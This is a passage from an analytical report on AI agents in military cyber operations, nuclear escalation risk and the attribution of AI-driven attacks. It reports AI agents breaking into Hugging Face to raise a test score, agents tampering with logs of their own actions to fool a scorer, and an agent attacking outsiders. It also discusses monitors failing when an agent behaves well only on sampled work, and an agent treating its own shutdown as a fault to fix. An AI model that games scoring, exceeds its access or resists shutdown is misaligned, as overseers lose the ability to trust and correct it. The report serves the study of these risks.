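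The Army keeps a closer watch on the agents it already uses on its own network. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said none of them "have strayed to this point". He also said a human safeguards all of their work for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Eubank plans to loosen the restrictions gradually as the agents improve, and the command's roadmap in the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* includes semi-autonomous agents by 2033. His assurance covers only a few months of closely supervised work, so it is weak evidence of how the agents would behave with more freedom.

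The military's main argument for giving AI agents more freedom is speed. *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* (TechRadar) quotes Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who said the Army defends its network at human speed while "our adversaries are doing it at machine speed". AFCEA reports that the Army asked 14 companies how it should respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. According to DefenseScoop, the exercise led to Project Griffin, whose agents would respond to intruders with a human operator or, perhaps in the future, alone. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that hostile actors will use AI whatever rules the United States adopts, so its own forces should not hold back.

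Speed is a strong argument for letting defensive agents act without approval, because an intruder with AI can finish a theft before a human has approved a response. The argument is weaker for offensive agents, because an attacker usually chooses when to begin and so often has time for a person to review the plan. The better reason to let an offensive agent act alone is that it may have to work where nobody can contact it, although a mistake would also be hardest to stop there.

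### The drone that never killed its operator

In 2023, Col. Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference a story that still comes up in arguments about military AI. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to fire. The drone killed the operator, and after its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

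The Air Force said it had never run such a simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any military AI has behaved. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents may break rules to score well, but it involved no weapon and no attempt to cut off a commander.

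### An intelligence agency's chat-monitoring agent

An AI could also damage surveillance by doing its assigned job badly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical case using a safety engineering method that covers failures of control as well as broken parts. In this case, an intelligence agency with legal access to suspected terrorists' chats uses an AI agent to read them. The agent must alert a human officer when it detects a plan for a bombing.

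Human supervisors decide how the agent should behave, and technical staff carry out those decisions by updating its software or changing which terms trigger an alert. The agent reads the chats and raises alerts. The supervisors then check its performance and decide whether to change anything, and the cycle repeats.

Each stage can go wrong. The supervisors might miscalculate the agent's error rate and make a harmful change. The staff might take so long to test and approve an update that the plotters have already adopted new code words. The agent might ignore an instruction to flag a certain word because the word produces too many false alarms. The agent could be right, and supervisors who forced it to obey would then send their officers many useless alerts.

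The supervisors have two ways to notice any of this. They read a sample of the chats, including some that the agent did not flag. When they hear about a bomb threat from another source, they also check whether the agent had raised an alert.

Sampling would fail if the agent could predict which messages the supervisors would read and behaved properly only on those. It can also fail without any deception, because plots are rare. If ten out of a million unflagged messages reveal a plot and the supervisors read a random 1 percent, they have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the ten. If the agent makes its mistakes only outside the sample, that chance drops to zero and the results look better than before.

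Outside reports do not depend on the agent's honesty, but they cover only plots that somebody else has discovered. The agency is monitoring the chats partly because it expects to find plots there that no other source would reveal. If the agent misses one of those, the supervisors hear nothing, just as they would if no plot existed, and they may first learn of it from the explosion. Outside reports would also be less independent if the agency used the same AI model to sort its other intelligence, since the agent and the sorting system could overlook the same code word.

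Barrett and colleagues do not estimate how likely these failures are, and some are much more speculative than others. Any agency could miscalculate an error rate, but it would be far stranger for an agent to hide a plot because it had developed a goal of its own. There is some evidence of milder deception, though. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI's agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions to convince the automated scorer. An agency could create a similar incentive by training its monitoring agent to do well on sampled chats.

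### A false report about a Chinese ship

The US military has reportedly already acted on a false AI-assisted intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the report, which circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

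According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot made up its conclusion. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready before officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

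The account comes from four unnamed sources. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

If the sources are right, the chatbot put false information into a system that people trusted, in a report formatted like any other. It did so without disobeying anyone or needing access to a weapon. Officials caught the error by asking where the claim had come from, much as NORAD's officers in 1979 had looked for satellite data to confirm an attack. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching them, which left the military relying on someone to become suspicious in time.

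### How likely experts think a loss of control is

None of these incidents left an AI permanently beyond human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some experts consider such a loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough, or harmful enough if it happened, that governments should prepare for it now. The report concluded that the AI systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help.

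It came out in February 2026, before the incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, Help Net Security reports. Amodei can see unreleased models that most experts cannot. But Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, concedes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that such warnings may have been a way to attract investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Alpert still takes the danger seriously, because the companies' agents had already attacked outsiders without being told to.

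To disrupt an agency without orders, an AI would need enough capability, a way into its systems and a reason to act. The Zero Energy test suggests that current models have much of the capability. To cause a lasting loss of control, an AI would also have to hide from people looking for it and survive their attempts to remove it. No public test has shown that an AI can do this.

Access is a bigger obstacle for an AI agent that starts outside an air-gapped network than for one the agency has installed. The installed agent may need only a mistaken instruction or excessive permissions to do harm.

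An AI could act against an agency without being hostile to it. The agent in Australia was looking for health statistics, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score. Similarly, an agency's own agent, if told to keep a network running no matter what, could treat an administrator's attempt to shut it down as another fault to fix.

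## How could the loss of surveillance or communications lead to war?

A government that suddenly can't monitor a rival or communicate with its own forces has to decide what to do before it knows the cause. War could follow if its leaders mistake the failure for the start of an attack, or fear that they will soon be unable to respond to one. No failure of this kind is known to have started a war. In the known cases, people had another source to check, or so many forces left that they didn't need to hurry.

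### Why leaders might respond to a failure with force

Military officers know that a country planning to destroy another's nuclear forces would want to disable its early warning first. If their own satellites and radars stop sending data during a crisis, they have to consider that missiles may already be on the way, and they may not find the fault before the missiles would land. The natural precaution is to raise the alert by dispersing bombers, sending submarines to sea and moving leaders to safety. The rival sees these movements but may not know about the failure, so it may suspect an attack and raise its own alert. An hour later, both sides have more reason to fear an attack, even though their only new evidence is each other's precautions.

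Leaders who lose contact with their own forces may also fear losing the ability to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who think an enemy is cutting their links to missiles and submarines may expect to lose that ability within hours. They could fire while orders still get through, or they could allow commanders to fire on their own authority if contact fails. Delegating the decision makes firing less urgent, but it leaves the choice to more people with less information. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, writes that a new nuclear state like North Korea would need only a small nudge to strike first. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens a preemptive strike if the government judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

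The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation even if its leaders died. People who worked on it later said that a crew in a deep bunker could order retaliation if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. Soviet leaders could therefore wait during an alarm, but Perimeter also made a communications failure one of the conditions for a launch. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that blinding a rival could set off a system of this sort.

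Spying can also look like preparation for an attack. When defenders find foreign code in a command network, they often cannot tell whether it is meant to read messages or block them. They might simply remove the code and complain in calm times, but in a crisis they might assume that the intruders are about to use it, and break into the rival's networks to find out what is planned. The rival may then discover that intrusion and draw the same conclusion. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2016 book.

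The last danger comes from the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems. In a conventional war, each side wants to cut the links that direct the other's ships, aircraft and troops, but some of those links also carry nuclear messages. America's Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, for example, serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack them to slow down a fleet, while the Americans would see an attack on their ability to order a nuclear strike. James Acton, a nuclear security expert whom Schneider quotes, argues that a long conventional war could severely degrade the nuclear command systems of one or both sides in this way. He adds that since the Cold War, scholars have paid little attention to the possibility that American systems would be the ones damaged.

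### Schneider's argument about networks

Researchers disagree about whether cyberattacks make nuclear war more likely. Schneider, who studies technology and security at Stanford University, thinks it depends largely on the structure of the network under attack.

A network consists of nodes, such as radars and command centres, and the links between them. A hub is a node with many links. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can keep working after losing a lot of nodes, but one that routes everything through a few hubs may fail entirely if it loses one or two. Hubs are still useful to governments because they are fast and efficient, and because keeping nuclear command in a few places makes it harder for a rogue officer to order a launch.

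Schneider distinguishes three routes to nuclear use. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to use nuclear weapons to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. Inadvertent escalation happens when fighting meant to stay conventional threatens, or seems to threaten, one side's nuclear forces. Accidental use happens without anyone deciding to use a weapon, for example because an order is misunderstood or a safety mechanism fails.

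Hubs encourage deliberate escalation because an attacker who is confident of paralysing the enemy by disabling one command centre has a reason to strike first. That reason is strongest when the nuclear and conventional networks are separate, since the attacker then knows exactly what the attack will hit. Entangling the two networks makes the attacker less certain, which discourages a planned first strike but makes it easier to hit something nuclear by mistake. If a network is complex, its operators may also not understand how a fault in one part will affect the rest. The table shows where Schneider expects each danger to be greatest.

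| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems share the network** | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear systems have their own network** | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

A government that separates its networks to avoid misunderstandings may give its enemy a clearer target. Schneider considers inadvertent and accidental use more likely than a deliberate first strike, because the most valuable hubs are also very hard to attack.

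During the Cold War, the United States relied on a few satellites to warn of a missile launch, and they rarely did anything else. Now many kinds of sensors serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, so losing one matters much less. But their data flows into a few processing centres, which have become the system's hubs.

An attacker could try to shut down one of these centres by cutting its power or cooling. Backup generators should soon get the centre running again, so Schneider reasons that this would be useful only to an attacker ready to strike almost immediately. Defenders can reason the same way, and might take a sudden blackout as a sign that missiles were about to follow. Attacking the cables and radio links into the centre is harder and often requires physical access.

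Schneider worries most about attacks that leave the network running but feed it false data. Computers can compare readings from many sensors and discard any that don't fit, but operators may not understand how the software produces its results. If they find even a small manipulation, they may stop trusting everything on their screens. A crew already on high alert could then make a terrible mistake.

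Schneider's argument is a persuasive guide to where to look, but she offers it as a set of hypotheses and does not test it against cases. The layout of real nuclear networks is also mostly secret. Her comparison with the internet, which can survive the loss of a great many nodes, concerns random losses. The physicist Albert-László Barabási, whose work she draws on, and his colleagues found in 2000 that networks like the internet fall apart much faster when someone deliberately removes the best-connected nodes, as an intelligent attacker would.

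### The Viasat attack and a nuclear version of it

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the network that managed the service, then sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and across Europe. The satellite was not damaged. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, though a Ukrainian official later said it was mainly a backup to land lines. In Germany, about 5,800 wind turbines kept turning, but their operator could no longer monitor them remotely.

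The European Union, the United States and Britain blamed Russia on 10 May, nearly eleven weeks later. No NATO country treated the damage on its territory as a reason to fight. The damage outside Ukraine was minor and could be fixed with new modems, and these governments were already responding to the invasion with sanctions and weapons for Ukraine. As far as anyone has disclosed, the service carried no nuclear messages, so losing it did not make any nuclear power fear for its forces.

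Companies are putting networks of thousands of satellites into low orbit. According to Ayala Arboleda (2026), in *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, no satellite there is believed to transmit launch orders or give early warning of missiles, though commercial ones might in the future.

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries are fighting a limited war at sea. The defender's warships use a commercial satellite service, and its nuclear command has quietly rented space on the same service as a backup. The attacker knows only about the warships and orders an AI agent to cut them off. The agent cannot tell which terminals belong to the ships. Instead, it breaks into the company's management network, as the Viasat hackers did, and disables every terminal, cutting off the nuclear bases as well as the ships.

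The defender's nuclear commanders now see a backup fail in the middle of a war. If one of their main links happens to be down for repairs, they may conclude that somebody is dismantling their nuclear command piece by piece. They put bombers on alert and give submarine captains more freedom to act if they lose contact. The attacker's leaders see the nuclear bombers by satellite. They think they have only interfered with some warships, so the alert looks unprovoked, and within a few hours of the operation against the fleet they start to discuss destroying the bombers on the ground.

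In Schneider's terms, this is inadvertent escalation through an entangled network with a hub. The hub may be easy to miss because the service uses thousands of satellites. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, has noted that spreading nuclear communications over many satellites forces an enemy to destroy more of them. This helps against missiles but does little against an intruder who can reach the controls on the ground. The institute also doubts that a mix of commercial, foreign and government satellites is the best choice for nuclear command, though such a mix is useful for most military purposes.

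The crisis could still stop at several points. The defender's commanders might wait if their main links worked. The attacker could have told its agent to ask before touching anything other than the warships' terminals. The defender might also have warned its enemy in advance that the service carried nuclear messages. An enemy who knew this might leave the service alone, so entanglement can protect a system as well as endanger it. But the enemy would also learn from the warning which service to attack if it ever wanted to disrupt nuclear command.

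### The failures of 1979, 1983 and 2010

NORAD's officers could dismiss the false alarm of November 1979 because their satellites had detected no launches. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was harder to dismiss because the satellites themselves had falsely reported launches.

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Before ground radars could have detected any missiles, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later admitted he had not been certain. The satellites had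 apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov's judgment was sound, but it depended partly on luck, because the false alarm happened to show a very small attack. Someone forging a warning could make the attack look as large as they liked. An officer who trusted the system more than Petrov did might also have reported the false alarm as genuine.

The third case involved lost control rather than a false warning. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles, for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to a badly installed circuit card and said that aircraft could still have launched the missiles if the President had ordered it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later wrote that the crews on the ground could not have fired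 the missiles or known whether an enemy was trying to fire them.

This failure put very little pressure on anyone to use the missiles before losing them. The United States was not in a crisis with another nuclear power, and it still had 400 other land-based missiles as well as its submarines and bombers. If a country with only a few dozen missiles had lost contact with most of them during a war, its leaders might have doubted that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

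### What AI changes

AI could give people less time to do what Petrov and the NORAD officers did. An agent that can steal data within minutes could presumably disable some systems as quickly. But leaders can take time to investigate a dead satellite link before they respond, unless the people who depend on it think that missiles are coming. The speed of an attack therefore matters most when the attack affects early warning.

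CSIS argues that AI in a country's own warning system might help calm a crisis. Wars are rare, so a program trained on past events would usually classify a burst of military activity as something less than war. This is reasonable but untested, and the same program might also misclassify a real attack as a false alarm. Some players in CSIS's wargames warned that if they cut a rival's communications, the rival's leaders would keep getting AI advice based on old information, and the advice would get worse just when it mattered most.

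An attacker with AI can also pursue many more targets at once. Schneider thinks it would be very difficult to disable a large share of a country's sensors, because the attacker would need a separate flaw and a separate way in for each type. AI agents can now do much of that work cheaply, so having many types of sensors offers less protection than it used to. It still offers some, because many of these systems aren't connected to the internet and others can be attacked only from nearby.

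Several failures at once are also harder to dismiss as an accident. In 2010, it was easy to believe that one faulty circuit card was to blame. If a satellite, an undersea cable and a command centre all failed within an hour, hardly anyone would think it was a coincidence. Yet unrelated failures do sometimes happen at the same time, as they did in November 2026. If a rush of urgent repairs caused several failures at once during a crisis, they could look very much like the start of a war.

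The effects of an AI attack may also surprise the government that ordered it. Sulmeyer described how hard such effects are to predict, and they are harder to predict when an agent chooses its own route. The agent could damage a warning system it was never told to touch. Its operators might find out only when the enemy raised its alert level, particularly if the agent stayed silent to avoid detection, as the US Army wants its future agents to do. The operators might then sincerely deny having attacked the system. An enemy with evidence of the attack would think they were lying and would have less reason to believe their next message.

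Fear of AI could create pressure even without an attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) worry that AI might help a rival find a way to stop the United States from retaliating. They work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, and they knew of no such breakthrough when they wrote. They are troubled by how slowly the weapons can change. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even a modest change to a warhead takes about ten years. They suggest developing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could disarm the country, but admit that this might start a destabilising arms race.

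### The evidence for restraint

Countries have rarely responded to cyberattacks with force. Schneider reviews studies of many past cyber operations, of their use in wars, and of how people respond to them in wargames and surveys. None of these studies found that cyber operations were associated with more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seemed to reduce tensions.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why cyberattacks might not lead to war. The physical damage is usually slight and temporary. Hacking is a clumsy way to threaten someone, because access is hard to get and easy to lose. Schneider and Sarah Kreps concluded that cyberattacks may not provoke the emotions that bombs do. Others point out that civilians and armed forces share so many networks that an attacker may hold back for fear of causing wider harm. People have also tended to be very cautious about nuclear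 alarms, especially when they suspect that hacking is the cause.

Doubt about who is responsible for an attack can also slow the response. In wargames described by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were unsure whether a government was behind an attack. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action".

CSIS tested the effect of a different uncertainty, about how much AI a rival uses in its military and intelligence networks. In 2023, it simulated a crisis between two invented nuclear powers with 29 people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. It told one group how much AI the rival used and did not tell the other. The rival then escalated according to a script. In the last round, it struck the players' early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear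 ones.

Even then, neither group expected its response to bring on a nuclear attack. Players saw a risk of another conventional strike on their nuclear forces, and the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly. But players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out, while those who did not know chose a stronger conventional attack, hoping that a show of force would end the fighting.

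With only 29 players, the experiment could have missed anything but a large difference, so it is weak evidence that AI has no effect on nuclear risk. The difference in conventional responses is more informative because it appeared despite the small sample. Players used more force because they did not know what they faced, which suggests that a crisis could escalate regardless of what the AI does.

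This seems to conflict with the theory that uncertainty keeps the peace. According to that theory, a government that cannot be sure a cyberattack will disable the enemy's missiles has a strong reason not to stake its survival on one. Schneider reports that wargame players with secret access to an enemy's systems could become overconfident, which she considers especially dangerous when that access threatened the enemy's second strike. A government that doubted its own cyber weapons would be less likely to make that mistake.

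Both views can be right, because uncertainty restrains a side that is considering an attack but frightens a side that has just lost its radars and doesn't know why. AI could weaken that restraint and add to that fear if it makes attacks more likely to succeed but leaves their side effects just as hard to predict.

Countries' past restraint is reassuring about the kinds of attack they have already experienced, such as theft, vandalism and short outages. The case that would matter most is an attack that blinds a nuclear power's early warning during a war, and the evidence is weakest there because no such attack is known to have happened.

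### The Cyber Surprise exercise

RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Cyber Surprise six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials played the cabinet members who advise the American president in an emergency. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes the scenario and how the players reacted.

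The scenario begins when American spies suddenly start to lose the access to Chinese networks that they have had for years. They learn that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs software flaws at an unprecedented speed, including the ones the Americans were using. At this point, China has only fixed its own computers and has not attacked anything.

Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications companies. Others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to China but is inconclusive. The attacks might come from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer control, or someone else exploiting the confusion.

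Many players favoured an aggressive response, such as sabotaging LING MAO or using whatever access to Chinese networks remained before they lost that too. Some suggested stealing the AI. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", and leaders might reason the same way about missiles they were about to lose contact with. The players feared a permanent shift in power more than a temporary setback, and some thought this justified risking retaliation. Yet they had little idea what LING MAO could do or how it compared with American systems. They also complained that the government had no plans ready for such a crisis.

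The exercise suggests that a country might provoke its rival simply by defending itself well. This is a real possibility now that AI is finding old software flaws everywhere and helping to repair them. An intelligence agency that loses sources because its rival has installed updates may still feel attacked.

Other RAND exercises suggest something similar. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who saw an advantage in moving first urged a more aggressive response. A newer game, Breakwater, explores when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from that game.

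None of these games can show how likely a war is. All six Cyber Surprise sessions used a scenario in which China seemed to be gaining a decisive lead, so they reveal little about what the same people would do if the lead were small or doubtful. RAND's published accounts, unlike those from CSIS, do not compare groups given different information, so it is hard to say which part of the story made the players aggressive. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games including Cyber Surprise, bases its findings on feedback from the players. Such feedback is useful for discovering arguments and missing plans, but it is a poor way to predict decisions because bad choices in a game kill nobody and advisers who recommend sabotage do not have to persuade a real president to order it.

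Real leaders may be more cautious than RAND's players. When American officials blamed hackers linked to China for breaking into systems connected to the CIA and the FBI in 2026, there was no public sign of the kind of retaliation the players had proposed. But those hackers were apparently stealing information, which both countries do routinely. The American government has not yet had to decide how to respond to a rival that is permanently shutting it out.

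## How can a government tell who, or what, is responsible?

Governments often need weeks to work out who attacked a network, and longer to name the attacker publicly, but leaders who have just lost a radar feed may have less than an hour to judge who is responsible. When the intruder is an AI, investigators lose some of their usual clues, though AI companies' records can supply new ones. They also have to consider that nobody may have ordered the attack.

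### How investigators trace an attack

In November 2014, hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and published its emails. The FBI blamed North Korea 25 days later. Its analysts had found that the data-wiping program resembled earlier North Korean ones and used internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean systems. The hackers had also demanded that Sony cancel a comedy about killing North Korea's leader, which suggested a motive. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks for years, and that what it saw there helped convince President Obama that North Korea was responsible.

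Each of these clues is weaker alone. Hackers can copy each other's code. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics put a forged marker in their program to make it look North Korean, and researchers noticed only because the marker did not match the rest of the code. An internet address often leads to a hijacked computer whose owner knows nothing about the attack, so investigators must get records from one owner after another, sometimes in several countries. Motive rules out few suspects when the victim is the Pentagon. Secret intelligence about what a rival's leaders ordered is usually the best evidence, but a government that publishes it may lose the source.

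Analysts often organise these clues with the Diamond Model, which links an attacker to its capabilities, infrastructure and victim. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) recommends the model for AI because analysts can fill in the other three parts even if they know almost nothing about the attacker.

### What investigators lose when an AI does the work

Security companies and governments keep profiles of known hacking groups, listing each group's preferred tools, how it breaks in and what it does next. These profiles become less useful if many groups use the same AI agents, as they already do with ARTEX.

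*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested how well a single AI model could imitate different groups. Claude Opus 4.6 played three Russian groups, one Chinese and one North Korean, with instructions based on each group's public profile. Each version attacked two simulated networks that other AI agents were defending. In all 20 runs, the attacker began with the same techniques. Differences between groups appeared only when it got deep into a network. In those runs, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques it used were also in the profile of the group it was imitating.

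Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model could pass for a state's hackers. Their finding about the first steps of an intrusion is persuasive, and it means defenders who catch an AI intruder early may learn little about who sent it. The evidence of successful impersonation is weaker. Hacking groups share many techniques, so an AI playing a Russian group might match the North Korean profile almost as well. The AI also never got in through a phishing email or used malicious software of its own, both of which help investigators tell real groups apart. Several of the researchers work for the company whose agent software they tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

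Human hackers also tend to work the same hours, make the same spelling mistakes and reuse account names. An AI agent can work around the clock, or keep the office hours of a country its operator wants to frame. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed cybersecurity and AI specialists about timing, and all of them doubted that it was a reliable clue.

Human hackers also buy stolen passwords on criminal markets and share servers with other groups, and any of these contacts may lead investigators to them. An AI that did everything itself would leave fewer such trails. If nobody was directing it, it might also make no demands. Sony's hackers announced what they wanted, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, which would have been hard to guess from the break-in.

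Bollinger and colleagues write that the usual question of who is responsible becomes a question of what is responsible. Investigators may have to decide whether they are dealing with an AI acting on its own, an AI that a person has taken over, or ordinary software behaving oddly under unusual conditions.

### What AI companies' records can show

Most of the best AI agents run on a model that a company hosts, and the company usually keeps records of what each account asked the model to do. But the victim of an attack has no access to those records, and the company can't see the attack on the victim's systems. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident as an example. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had separately noticed something strange in its own test, but neither could explain the whole incident until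 they connected their investigations.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to connect an AI agent to the account behind it. Investigators plant something distinctive where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference number in a file. The agent passes the file's contents to its AI model, so the number ends up in the AI company's logs. Investigators then give the company the number and the time, and the company searches its logs for the account that received the number.

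A careful attacker could remove the number by rewriting everything the agent reads before the model sees it. Investigators could instead plant a secret, random combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject, layout and style. If they chose five independent features that each appeared by chance in one session out of ten, all five would appear together in one session out of 100,000. That would give the company a short list of accounts to examine. In tests, the simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to remove them, and the combinations held up well against rewriting.

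This would work best for accidents and for criminals who use a well-known company's model. It would not work for an agent running on its operator's own computers, or for one that had finished its task before investigators could plant anything. Most ARTEX users ran Chinese models, and a Chinese company might not answer an American request during a crisis. Even a successful search leads only to an account, which may be stolen or belong to a front company.

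Investigators may be able to identify the AI product without the company's help. *AgenTag* (2026) found that AI coding agents can be recognised by their writing habits, mainly in the notes they attach to changes in a program, even after the labels that agents use to identify themselves are removed. The code itself was a much weaker clue. This evidence comes from ordinary programming, and an intruder has less reason to write notes. Identifying the product also does little to show who was using it, unless only one company or government has the model.

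Computing also leaves records. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that the most capable models need at least eight to 16 specialised chips to run, and that only a few companies provide this kind of computing on a large scale. These companies' billing and usage records could show who was running a model heavily during an attack. But investigators usually need a court order or the company's voluntary cooperation to see them, so they probably would not have them within the hour.

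### Looking for an uncontrolled AI in public sources

Bollinger and colleagues want analysts to use information that anyone can collect to watch for a loss of control, so that governments do not have to wait for AI companies to report one. They interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 kinds of trace by how easily analysts could find them and how much they would reveal.

Only two kinds scored high on both. The first is conversations in which users catch an AI deceiving them or ignoring instructions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts for this. It found 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. The second kind is effort out of proportion to the goal, such as an intruder using state-level skill on a trivial target.

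More direct evidence is harder to find. An AI copying itself across the internet would be strong evidence, but Bollinger and colleagues think outsiders are unlikely to notice it unless regulators can get companies' records. They also suggest watching internet traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, since an agent that depends on one of these models must keep contacting the company that runs it. But many ordinary programmers also contact these companies regularly, and an agent running on its own hardware would not need to. One security engineer said of years of attempts to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that."

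The proposal is more promising for tracking how AI systems behave in general than for explaining a particular failure. A transcript of a chatbot lying to a customer would not help explain why a military network went down, and classified networks produce no public transcripts. Disproportionate effort is also poor evidence that no person is directing an AI agent, because an agent working for a criminal could be just as thorough as an uncontrolled one.

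Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their methods on a confirmed loss of control because there had not been one. The Hugging Face and Australian incidents, which came to light soon after the paper, give some idea of how well the methods would work. In both cases, the companies identified the culprit through their own investigations, not from public sources.

There is still a good argument for outside monitoring, because a company may not notice what its agents are doing or may prefer not to say. Bollinger and colleagues also point out that an escaped AI is easiest to trace to its developer before it acquires computers of its own. They propose an independent international monitoring body that would cost about $50 million over its first two or three years. The methods are largely untested, so a smaller trial on known incidents would be a sensible first step.

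### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, RAND asked players to respond to a huge cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

The 50 players acted as cabinet members and a facilitator played the national security adviser, as in Cyber Surprise. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Eleven of the officials played in the last session, which had no analysts.

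In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players must advise the President without knowing who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks around the world and have started taking over factories, but they have not communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

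In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on who or what they suspected. They said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move quickly to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

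These responses conflicted, because the United States could not easily mobilise against China while asking it to help contain an AI. Waiting for better evidence was also hard, because players who feared more attacks leaned towards aggressive measures.

The players did identify some steps they would take whoever was responsible:

- strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications
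- isolate data centres that might be compromised
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

RAND calls these "no-regret" responses, but they still carry some risk. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital, with no benefit if the data centre turned out to be clean. Better defences are the safest choice, though a nervous rival might see sudden activity around military command systems as preparation for war.

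The players also wanted a reliable way to find out who had made or owned an AI agent, and whether it had attacked by accident or on purpose. In all four sessions they said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against an uncontrolled AI, and they suggested setting up a private channel with Beijing in advance.

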